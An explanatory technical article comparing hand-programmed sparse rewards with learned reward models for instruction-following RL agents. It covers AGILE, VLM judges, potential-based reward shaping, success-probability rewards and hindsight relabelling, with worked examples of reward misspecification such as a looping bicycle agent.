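# Learned reward functions and hand-designed sparse rewards for agents that follow instructions

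## Two ways to reward an agent for following an instruction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a room with a robot arm, and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In instruction following, the agent also receives a sentence that states the task. The reward has to depend on that sentence, since the same arrangement of blocks may be right under one instruction and wrong under another. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that wider use of instruction following requires an automatic way to evaluate whether the agent has completed the task.

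Researchers reward an agent for following an instruction in two main ways. They can write a program that inspects the environment and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, or they can train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score how well a state or a whole attempt fulfils the instruction.

### What a programmer has to write

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained agents on commands such as "put the red circle above the blue square". The agent works in a five-by-five grid containing circular, triangular and square blocks in three colours. It moves one cell at a time, picks blocks up and puts them down. A short program checks whether the agent has carried out this command. It reads the position of every block from the simulator and returns 1 if a red circle is in the cell above the blue square,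 and 0 otherwise. This output is a sparse binary reward because it is 1 only when the agent has carried out the instruction. It is also a ground-truth reward, meaning that it comes from a human judge or from a program with access to the true state of the world.

Even for simple instructions, the programmer has to decide what the words mean, such as whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left, or whether a circle counts if the agent is still carrying it. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" means the cell immediately above. One program could then cover all 990 instructions in their small formal language.

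"Build an L-like shape from red blocks" is harder. The L can stand anywhere on the grid and point in any direction, and irrelevant blue blocks may be present, so no single picture defines success. In the shape-building tasks that Bahdanau and colleagues designed, 36 instructions had about 390 million correct end states in total. Even a two-by-two square, which fits on the grid in only 16 positions, has more than 14 million correct states, because the square can have three colours, the agent can stand in any of 25 cells, and the four leftover blocks can have 5,985 layouts and two colours.

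A checker does not have to list these states, and the researchers grant that they could have written one. They worry about extending it, because each new word needs new code, and writing a checker for unrestricted English, with its vagueness, would require solving language understanding first.

Benchmark designers usually get around this by controlling the language themselves. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presents a grid world of the same name, with instructions in an artificial subset of English. The grammar yields about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, and a single "verifier" can check all of them because the designers fixed the meaning of every phrase. For example, "go to a red door" succeeds at any red door, and two commands joined by "and" can be carried out in either order. LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, computes its reward without interpreting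 English. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) explains that each LIBERO sentence comes with a matching logical formula that lists conditions on the objects, and the reward is 1 when every condition holds.

Commercial video games rarely expose their internal state, so neither trick works there. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) evaluated an agent across such games using checks that read on-screen text and pixel colours. Where a check was hard to write, five people watched and rated each video of the agent.

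Programmed checkers also make mistakes. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the robot has to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm, even if it hasn't shaken it. If that verdict were used in training, a robot that only lifted the bottle would receive a false positive reward, meaning a reward for an instruction it has not fulfilled. The opposite error, withholding reward from an agent that did fulfil the instruction, is a false negative reward. "Ground truth" in this literature therefore means the verdict of the rule or the judge, and the rule can misrepresent the instruction.

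### Policy, return and exploration

The agent chooses its actions with a policy, usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability to each possible action. An instruction-conditioned policy takes in the text of the instruction as well. One attempt at a task is an episode, which starts from some initial layout and runs until success or a time limit, and a recorded attempt is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

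G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the value Bahdanau and colleagues used, a single reward of 1 adds about 0.91 to the return if it comes on the tenth step and about 0.75 if it comes on the thirtieth. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return, so it favors faster success. In BabyAI, the reward itself is also larger for faster success. According to *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that finishes after N of the H steps allowed receives 1 − 0.9 N/H, or 0.55 if it finishes halfway through, and an agent that never finishes receives 0.

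A sparse reward gives the agent no hint about how to succeed. The agent has to explore, trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and all its attempts score the same until one succeeds by luck. Many current algorithms run a group of rollouts on the same task and strengthen the actions from those that beat the group's average. With eight rollouts per group, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time gets at least one success in about 94% of groups. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, more than 99% of groups contain no successes, so no rollout beats the average and the algorithm has no actions to strengthen.

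*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports this pattern in models that solve puzzles by generating video. A success-only reward was enough for mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often. On two harder puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban, the starting model almost never succeeded, and the same reward gave little useful signal.

The usual remedy is a dense reward, which carries information at many steps of an episode. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives both forms for a state s and a goal g. The sparse reward is R(s, g) = 1 if s accomplishes g and 0 otherwise, and the dense reward is R(s, g) = −d(s, g), where d measures how far the state is from the goal. In the block world, d could be the number of cells between the red circle and its target, so that each step carrying the circle closer raises the reward. However,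 someone has to choose d, and this distance doesn't change until the agent picks up the circle, so the reward gives no guidance before then. Adding extra reward to speed up learning, ideally without changing which behaviour is best, is called reward shaping.

### Where a learned reward comes from

The training data for a reward model can be as simple as pictures of completed tasks. Bahdanau and colleagues paired each instruction with examples of states that satisfy it, then trained a network to distinguish these pairs from pairs of an instruction and a state the agent reached while attempting it. If the instruction is to build an L shape, the person supplying the pictures can choose them by recognising the shape, without having to define it.

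Demonstrations record how somebody got to the goal as well as the goal itself. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from them a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour looks sensible, but many different rewards explain the same behaviour, as Yu and colleagues note. The maximum-entropy version narrows the choice by assuming that people produce a demonstration τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. It then fits R to make the recorded demonstrations as likely as possible.

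People can also judge attempts instead of making them, either by labelling a rollout as a success or failure or by picking the better of two rollouts. The SIMA Team collected both kinds of judgement. To learn a reward function R from comparisons, researchers commonly assume that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), and fit R to the recorded choices. Under this assumption, a bigger gap in reward makes the choice more predictable.

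The newest source of reward is the vision-language model (VLM), a pretrained model that takes images or video together with text. Its appeal is clearest on real robots, where the alternatives, according to *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026), are laborious human labelling or brittle handmade objectives. Some researchers base the reward on how closely a VLM's encoding of the camera image matches its encoding of the instruction. Others have the model grade the attempt. When the SIMA Team let its agent practise in a game it had never trained on, Google's Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and 50 or more counted as success. The team had adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with a small set of human comparisons.

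A VLM can also be trained further to judge whether an agent has followed an instruction. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained one on 52,598 recorded episodes to read an instruction and ten video frames and output the probability that the robot had completed the task by the end. Other AI models labelled about a fifth of those episodes, so the training data mixes human and machine judgement.

### Source and density are separate choices

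A program or a network can produce either kind of reward. Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, has a programmed dense reward. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's pick-and-place reward guides the arm to reach the object, grasp it and move it to the goal.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a sparse and a dense reward model for the same robot policies. These policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a vision-language model (VLM) and output movements. The sparse reward model is a small image classifier that gives a reward of 1 when it estimates the probability of success at 0.5 or higher. The dense one is a VLM that takes four consecutive frames as input and gives a progress reward, which measures how far the task has advanced. The VLM scores progress as a whole number from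 0 to 10, and the researchers divide that score by ten.

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmed** | LIBERO: 1 when every condition in the task's formula holds | Meta-World: graded reward for reaching, grasping and moving the object |
| **Learned** | Jiang and colleagues: success classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 | Jiang and colleagues: VLM progress score at each step |

Experiments described as "learned versus sparse" often compare a learned dense reward with a handwritten sparse one. If the learned reward wins, the reason may be that it came from data, or only that it gave the agent feedback more often, in which case a handwritten dense reward might have done as well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the reward's source and density separately.

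Bahdanau and colleagues compared two sparse rewards, one learned and one from a hand-designed binary checker. Their method, AGILE, converts the reward model's probability into a 1 or a 0 at a cut-off of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues compared dense and sparse learned rewards, changing only the reward model. The agent learned faster early on with the dense reward, but reached a similar final level with both. But comparing two sparse rewards does not perfectly separate the effect of learning the reward from the effect of sparsity. A binary reward model with many false positives gives reward more often than an accurate checker would, so it can be less sparse in practice.

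### Reward models and auxiliary objectives

Some agents contain a network that predicts reward and yet has no say in what the agent earns. This is one example of an auxiliary prediction objective, an extra training loss that improves the agent's internal representation but pays it nothing. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

L = L_RL + β L_aux

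The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, the second is the error in predicting something, such as the next image or the upcoming reward, and β sets the weight of the prediction error. Both terms train the same shared layers of the network. The part that makes the prediction is not used after training.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) had an agent predict its next reward. They stress that the predictor serves only to shape the agent's features. They could therefore train it on samples in which half the examples contained a reward, however rare rewards were in the game, without biasing the policy.

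Errors in a reward model change the agent's goal, so the agent may learn to produce states that the model overrates. A bad auxiliary predictor doesn't change the goal, and at worst fills the shared layers with features that don't help. An agent can also use both a reward model and an auxiliary predictor. Combining a programmed reward with an auxiliary objective is a common and quite strong baseline.

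### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Bahdanau and colleagues state that a policy trained on a reward model should be compared with one trained by the same algorithm on the ground-truth reward. Both policies should also use the same network, and adding an auxiliary objective to the training of only one changes the algorithm.

The version of the programmed reward also needs to be specified. After Meta-World's release, a new set of handwritten rewards replaced the original, and later papers compared results across the two. McLean and colleagues reran one method, PaCo, on the benchmark's ten-task set and got 26.2% success with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. A reward model tested against "the Meta-World reward" could look excellent or mediocre depending on which version was installed.

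Data is harder to equalise, because a checker needs no examples and a reward model may need a hundred thousand. Sometimes the same examples could have trained the policy directly by imitation. A fair comparison requires reporting how many examples were used or letting the baseline use them too.

The baseline has an advantage in the block world because its checker uses exact positions from the true state, while the reward model gets only an image. Bahdanau and colleagues call the baseline privileged for this reason. The same checker was also used to count successes in the final evaluation, so the baseline was trained on the measure used to evaluate it. Given these advantages, a tie is a good result for the reward model.

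The last factor is the interaction budget, the amount of experience each method may collect. Jiang and colleagues allowed every method 2,500 rollouts in the environment for each group of ten LIBERO tasks. The baseline used them to improve the policy directly. Their own method used them to train a video model of the environment, and the policy then practised inside that model, where rollouts did not count against the limit. The budgets were therefore equal in environment rollouts but not in total practice. On a physical robot, the number of environment rollouts usually matters more, because each one takes time and wears the hardware.

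## What theory says about sparse and learned rewards

A probability calculation shows how often a sparse binary reward stalls training, and a 1999 theorem identifies the kinds of extra reward that can be added without changing which policies are optimal.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Suppose the agent attempts the same task n times and succeeds each time with probability p. An algorithm that compares these rollouts with one another can learn only from a group that contains both a success and a failure. All n rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and all succeed with probability pⁿ, so the chance of a usable group is

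1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

With groups of eight, the share of usable groups is about 8% at p = 0.01, 34% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.5. The formula is symmetric, so the share is also 34% for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) defines medium difficulty as the range of success rates at which at least 80% of groups are usable, which is about 18% to 82% for groups of eight.

A usable group can also be more or less informative. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out by how much for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this type. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If k of the n rollouts succeed, the first update to the policy is

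[√(k(n − k)) / n] × (d₊ − d₋)

Here d₊ is the average change to the network's weights that would make the successful rollouts more likely, and d₋ is the same for the failed ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. A single success therefore gives a factor two thirds as large as an even split, so when successes are rare, the update shrinks mainly because of the groups that contain none.

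Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which the language model Llama-3.1-8B had tried 64 times. About 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. The model had failed every attempt on 4% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2%. A bigger group doesn't help with a problem whose true success rate is 0 or 1. The formula depends only on p and n, so it also applies to a robot or a grid-world agent.

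One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to keep sampling until the training batch holds only mixed groups. This avoids empty updates, but the agent still has to run the rollouts that are discarded. At p = 0.01, it has to run about 13 groups of eight to get one usable group, which is slow on a physical robot.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, describe a training run that stalled at a success rate where most groups of attempts carry no signal. For groups of eight, they calculate that this happens below p = 0.083. They gave a small coding model different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, then trained each version with an all-or-nothing reward for passing unit tests. The version with the most fine-tuning began with the highest success rate, 18.7% on average. In one run, its rate fell to 8.5% after 50 steps of reinforcement learning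 and to 2% after 200, where only about 15% of groups carry a signal. A larger model that started between 35% and 41% did not collapse. The missing signal explains why the small model had trouble recovering, but not why its success rate fell, because a group without signal does not change the policy. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to fine-tuning that had made the model's attempts too similar.

### Bonuses that make an agent loop

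A dense reward gives the agent something to learn from before its first success, but it can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper of that name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A bicycle has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Every move between positions earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal.

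A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still costs 1, so going forward and back earns 1. With no discounting, the agent can always raise its return by making one more loop before it finishes, so the best plan is never to finish. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who saw this in practice in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for driving toward the goal and no penalty for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example from robot soccer, where a bonus for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

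The fix is to subtract for a backward move the same bonus that a forward move adds. Each position along the row has a number called its potential, in this case 0, 3, 6 and 9. The bonus for a move is the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. Going forward and back adds 3 and then subtracts 3, so the loop again has a total reward of −2, as it did without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and for a move from state s to state s′ add the bonus

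F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential at the end of the episode is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

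The same sum can start at any later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, the bonus changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This lowers the value of every action available in s by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. The condition on the final potential matters in tasks with a time limit. If time runs out in a state of high potential and the designer has not set the final potential to 0, the agent earns a reward for ending in that state.

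The theorem holds for any Φ, including a badly wrong one. According to the Brown University slides, a poor potential can send exploration in useless directions and slow learning. The damage is limited because the best policy does not change. The slides also include the converse, that for any shaping bonus without this form, there is some environment where it misleads the agent. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

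The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), the expected return from s under the best policy. Finding V* amounts to solving the task, so designers use rough estimates. Klassen's example is a grid world where each move works 80% of the time and gives a reward of −1. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives about the number of moves needed, and the potential is minus that number.

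Potential-based shaping doesn't help with the empty groups, however. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the bonus adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to each. An algorithm that compares total rewards subtracts the group's average, which cancels the bonus. This shaping helps algorithms that learn from individual steps. Distinguishing failed rollouts by their total rewards requires a bonus that isn't potential-based, and the theorem doesn't cover such bonuses.

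### The dense signal inside a sparse outcome

The designer need not invent the dense signal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, start from the observation that a success-or-failure outcome already defines a number at every earlier step. Let S be 1 if the episode ends in success and 0 otherwise, and let H_t be everything the agent has observed up to step t. Then

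p_t = P(S = 1 | H_t)

is the probability that this policy will succeed, given what has happened so far. At the start of an episode it is the policy's ordinary success rate, and at the end it is 1 or 0.

Their first theorem is that the average of p_{t+1}, given H_t, equals p_t. Suppose a robot about to grasp a bowl has a 0.6 chance of completing the task. Half the time the grasp is firm and the chance rises to 0.9; otherwise the bowl slips and the chance falls to 0.3. The average of 0.9 and 0.3 must equal the earlier 0.6, because if the robot could expect its chance to rise on average, the earlier estimate would have been too low.

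This makes it possible to learn p_t backward from the end. At the last step, the training target is the outcome S. At each earlier step, the target is the prediction for the next step, a method called bootstrapping. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the target. So if the predictions at step t + 1 are right, the best prediction at step t is the average of p_{t+1}, which is p_t. The second theorem follows from repeating this argument from the last step back to the first. This training requires no labels for intermediate steps and no demonstrations.

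A simpler method uses the final outcome as the target at every step. This target also averages p_t, but it is noisier. In the bowl example, the outcome has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the next step's probability, 0.9 or 0.3, has a variance of 0.09. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on the LIBERO robot-arm tasks. They measured how consistently the predictions rose during expert demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bootstrapping scored 0.84 and the simpler method scored 0.37. But the simpler method was slightly better at judging the final result, with a mean squared error of 0.04 against 0.06.

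The theorems describe an ideal predictor with unlimited data, the full history and a fixed policy, whereas eVTA₀, the reward model that Wu and colleagues built, uses a window of five recent observations. They also gave failed rollouts final targets between 0 and 1, according to how closely they resembled successful ones, reasoning that some had merely run out of time. A model trained on those targets no longer estimates the plain probability of success. The method also needs a checker or a person to supply the sparse outcomes, and their accuracy limits the quality of the dense reward.

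### Success probability and the value function

The value function of a policy is the expected return from a given point onward. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and γ is 1, the expected return is the probability of success, so p_t is the value function of the current policy. The ideal potential, V*, is the value function of the best policy, and it differs from p_t until the agent has learned a policy that is equally good.

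Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network, called the critic, to estimate the current policy's value. With a sparse final reward and no discounting, the critic and eVTA₀ have the same target. A separate success predictor can therefore improve on the critic only by estimating that target better, for example because it has more data. eVTA₀ had learned from 1,600 rollouts with known outcomes before policy training began.

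Potential-based shaping can use the prediction by setting Φ = p_t before the end of the episode and Φ = 0 at the end, while keeping the true outcome S as the main reward. With γ = 1, the reward at the last step is S − p_{T−1}, and the reward at each earlier step is the change in the predicted probability of success. The total is S − p₀, which is the true outcome minus a constant.

Wu and colleagues replace the sparse reward with a reward of p_t − 1 at each step. They first considered using p_t itself, but p_t is never negative, so an agent could collect more reward by prolonging the episode without improving its chances. With p_t − 1, every extra step adds a penalty, which is small when success looks likely. They reported better policies than with a binary reward, though the shaping theorem covers neither p_t nor p_t − 1. The sum of p_t over an episode doesn't telescope, because every intermediate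 value stays in the total. Subtracting 1 at each step leaves the order of the states unchanged but lowers the total by the length of the episode, which varies.

A hypothetical example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the predictor stays fixed while the policy changes, and an episode can last up to 100 steps. Policy A always succeeds after 60 steps, by a route the predictor scores at 0.2 because earlier attempts along it failed. Policy B never succeeds, but stays for all 100 steps in a position the predictor scores at 0.6.

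| Reward | Policy A (always succeeds) | Policy B (never succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| p_t at each step | 12 | 60 |
| p_t − 1 at each step | −48 | −40 |
| True outcome plus potential-based bonus | 1 − p₀ | −p₀ |

The failing policy scores higher than the successful one under the first two rewards. Under the reward in the last row, the successful policy scores exactly 1 more, however wrong the predictor is. Wu and colleagues also describe a version of their method that retrains the predictor on new rollouts, which should lower the score of the hovering position once enough failed rollouts have passed through that position.

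When every rollout in a group has failed, an algorithm that compares totals can still use p_t − 1, because it gives different totals to different failures. The potential-based version gives all of those rollouts the same total, −p₀. If a trustworthy checker is available and the algorithm learns step by step, the potential-based version is the safer way to use a learned predictor.

### Learning from failures by changing the goal

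Another approach leaves the reward sparse and changes the goal after the attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit per step and has to reach a random target pattern. The reward is −1 at every step until the pattern matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will in practice never receive any reward but −1.

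However, each failed episode still ends in some pattern, and the agent's actions were a correct way to reach that pattern. So the algorithm stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the pattern the agent reached as the goal. For the second copy, the same programmed check computes the rewards again, now with a success at the end. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the task for up to 13 bits without this relabelling and for up to 50 with it.

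Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their algorithm solved none of the tasks with a sparse reward alone, but solved all of them almost perfectly when they added relabelling. For the pick-up task, they had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. The most useful substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode.

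They also tried replacing the sparse reward with several simple rewards based on the object's distance from the target. The arm then failed at every task, with or without relabelling, and sometimes learned not to touch the box, since pushing it in the wrong direction lowered the reward. This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which applies to bonuses added to the original reward and doesn't guarantee how fast an agent learns.

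Hindsight relabelling needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose, because the agent was pursuing a different goal when it acted. Ordinary GRPO isn't off-policy, because it learns from the current policy's attempts at the instruction it was given. Hindsight relabelling also needs a way to find a goal that a given state fulfils. This is trivial for the robot arm, because the goal is a position for the object and the object always has a position.

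That last requirement is difficult to meet when goals are sentences. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) notes that several instructions can fit the same state, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", and that there is no ready-made procedure for converting a state into an instruction. Many states also fulfil no instruction that anyone would give. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) therefore relabels only when the robot has interacted with an object.

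A programmed checker solves only part of the problem, because it tests a sentence that somebody has already proposed. With the 990 instructions that Bahdanau and colleagues used, a program could try them all on each final state. With BabyAI's 10¹⁹ it could not. Researchers have found several ways to produce the sentence:

- *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) relies on a programmed "language supervisor" that lists instructions fitting the current state.
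- *HIGhER* (2019) trains a network on the agent's successful episodes to write an instruction for a given state, then uses it to relabel the failures. This worked in BabyAI, but the agent needs some successes before the network has anything to learn from.
- *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* uses a pretrained vision-language model, which needs neither rewards from the environment nor human labels for the task.
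- *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model propose instructions that fit what the agent did in unsuccessful episodes.

A network that relabels episodes can generate the wrong instruction. If it labels an episode "lift a banana" when the agent lifted a lemon, the agent receives a false positive reward. Relabelling with a learned network therefore brings back the errors of a learned reward, unless a programmed checker can confirm the new instruction.

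### The size and location of errors

How much harm such errors do depends on facts that no theorem supplies. Suppose a learned success detector gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each episode. It accepts a fraction f of failures and rejects a fraction m of successes. A policy with true success rate p then earns on average

f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p = f + (1 − m − f)p

If f and m don't depend on what the agent does and sum to less than 1, this average rises whenever p rises. The policy that earns the most reward from the detector is then also the one that succeeds most often, and the errors only make learning noisier, though the noise can be considerable. With p = 0.01, f = 0.05 and m = 0, about 39% of groups of eight rollouts contain both a rewarded and an unrewarded rollout, compared with 8% under a perfect checker, but 83% of the rewards are false.

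In practice f is unlikely to stay the same. Suppose the detector makes most of its mistakes on one arrangement, a bowl held just above the plate, which it accepts 60% of the time. A policy that always holds the bowl there earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that places the bowl on the plate only half the time earns about 0.5. Training will favour the first policy, even if the arrangement was so rare in the test data that the detector's measured error rate was tiny. This is one reason to expect false positives to do more harm than false negatives.

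Training also changes which states the agent visits, so an error rate measured on one policy's rollouts may not hold for the next policy. When a reward model has learned mainly from expert demonstrations, Wu and colleagues expect its errors to be worst on failed and clumsy attempts, which are rare in the demonstrations but make up nearly all of an agent's attempts at the start of training.

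## Learned and programmed rewards compared in grid worlds

Bahdanau and colleagues tested how much a learned reward's errors matter in practice by training two agents in their block world with the same learning algorithm, one rewarded by a programmed checker and the other by a reward model. Their method is called AGILE, short for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples.

### How AGILE trains a reward model

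AGILE trains the policy and the reward model at the same time. The reward model, also called the discriminator, takes an image of the grid and an instruction, and outputs D(c, s), its estimate of the probability that state s fulfils instruction c. The two networks have a similar structure but share no weights.

The reward model learns from two collections of instruction-state pairs. The example set E is fixed, and in each of its pairs the state fulfils the instruction. The buffer B holds 100,000 recent states from the agent's own attempts, each paired with the instruction the agent was following. Training treats every pair in E as a success and every pair in B as a failure, and adjusts the network to lower the loss

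L = mean over B of [−log(1 − D(c, s))] + mean over E of [−log D(c, s)]

The first term is small when the model scores the agent's states near 0, and the second is small when it scores the examples near 1. Nobody has to label the agent's states.

The policy's reward at each step is

r = [D(c, s) > 0.5]

where the brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Episodes last 30 steps and do not stop at success, so an agent that reaches a goal state early can stay there and collect the reward again at every step.

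AGILE adapts Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator to distinguish an agent's behaviour from an expert's on a single task. GAIL's discriminator takes both states and actions as input. AGILE drops the actions, so the examples can be pictures of completed tasks, and adds the instruction, so one model can cover many tasks.

### When the agent starts to succeed

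At the start of training, nearly all of the agent's states are failures. As the agent improves, more and more of the buffer consists of successes that the loss treats as failures. These false negatives in the reward model's training data can cause false negative rewards.

The form of the loss shows how this happens. With equal numbers of pairs from E and B, the output that minimises it is

D*(c, s) = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

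where p₊ is the frequency of the pair in the example set and p₋ is its frequency in the buffer. An untrained agent almost never reaches a goal state, so p₋ is close to 0 and D* is close to 1. Now suppose that the agent has learned to reach the goal on step 8 and stay there. Then 23 of its 30 states, or 77%, are goal states. If they are distributed like the examples, D* is 1/(1 + 0.77), or about 0.56, which is barely above the cut-off. Any goal state that makes up more than about 1.3 times as large a share of the agent's successes as of the examples drops below 0.5. The agent then gets no reward for carrying out the instruction correctly, and the policy gets worse.

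Bahdanau and colleagues deal with this by ranking the agent's states by D and using only the lowest-scoring ρ percent as negative examples, since the highest-scoring states are the most likely to be real successes. They call ρ the anticipated negative rate, and 25% worked best.

A training step with made-up numbers shows what the ranking does. For simplicity, all the pairs have the instruction "put the red circle above the blue square", although real batches mix instructions. The step draws two examples, which the model scores at 0.8 and 0.6, and eight of the agent's states:

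| Agent's state | Score D | Used as a negative? | Reward if the agent visits it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle directly above the square | 0.92 | No | 1 |
| Circle to the left of the square | 0.71 | No | 1 (false positive) |
| Circle two cells above the square | 0.55 | No | 1 (false positive) |
| Three other failures | 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 | No | 0 |
| Two clear failures | 0.10, 0.05 | Yes | 0 |

With ρ at 25%, only the last two states count as negatives. Their mean loss is 0.08, the mean loss on the two examples is 0.37, and the total is 0.45. The update raises the scores of the two examples and lowers those of the two clear failures. If the step had used all eight states, the real success would have contributed 43% of the loss on negatives, and the update would have pushed its score down more than any other.

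A drawback of the ranking is that it also discards the two near misses. This step does not directly correct the reward model on them, so the model may keep rewarding them for some time. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that too small a ρ can deprive the model of its most informative negative examples, and they recommend tuning ρ for each task. The best value, 25%, is at least consistent with the calculation above, in which about 23% of a competent agent's states are still failures.

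The published pseudocode doesn't quite match the description of the method. Each batch takes 128 examples and is meant to include 128 negatives, but at ρ = 25% the formula draws only about 171 of the agent's states, and discarding the top 75% would leave 43. Drawing 512 would leave the intended 128.

### The results on spatial instructions

The main task, GridLU-Relations, covers five relations between objects: above, below, left of, right of, and in the same place. In 840 of its 990 instructions, the agent must bring one block into a given relation with another. In the other 150, the agent itself must move next to or onto a block. Each episode also includes a distractor block. The instructions are formulas, such as NorthFrom(AGENT, Shape('triangle', SCENE)), and the usual network is assembled from them, with one module for each word. Luketina and colleagues found artificial language in most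 of the work they surveyed at the time, and explained that it makes data easy to obtain and limits the difficulty of the problem.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained both agents for 5 × 10⁸ steps with A3C, an algorithm that uses a critic and has several copies of the agent practise in parallel. They repeated each experiment five times. The agent trained on the reward model learned faster than the one trained on the programmed checker and ended with a success rate of 99.5%.

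The agent trained on the programmed reward learned about as fast as AGILE's once it also had an auxiliary objective, predicting whether a reward was about to arrive. Its success rate reached 99.9%, compared with 99.5% for AGILE's. The learned reward therefore beat the programmed reward alone and roughly tied with the programmed reward plus the auxiliary objective.

AGILE also worked without the modules that follow the instruction's grammar. With a general-purpose encoder that reads the instruction as a plain sequence of words, it reached 97.5% and trained almost as fast as the same network did with the programmed reward and reward prediction. In another test, the researchers left 10% of the instructions out of training. These were new combinations of familiar words, and the agent did as well on them as on the others, so it had not simply memorised a goal for each instruction.

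With larger values of ρ, training started faster, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern. At ρ = 25%, the agent's performance remained stable and the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. Bahdanau and colleagues also found it crucial to limit the size of the reward model's weights.

The comparison could favour AGILE because the baseline used the same settings as the AGILE policy, such as the learning rate and the weight on random exploration. Identical settings keep the comparison simple, but the best settings for one reward are not always the best for another, so a separately tuned baseline might have learned faster.

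### The price in examples, and harder tasks

AGILE needed about 130,000 examples, or around 130 per instruction, to reach its best performance. With 8,000, or about eight per instruction, its agent succeeded 50–60% of the time. These scores are each agent's highest at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance.

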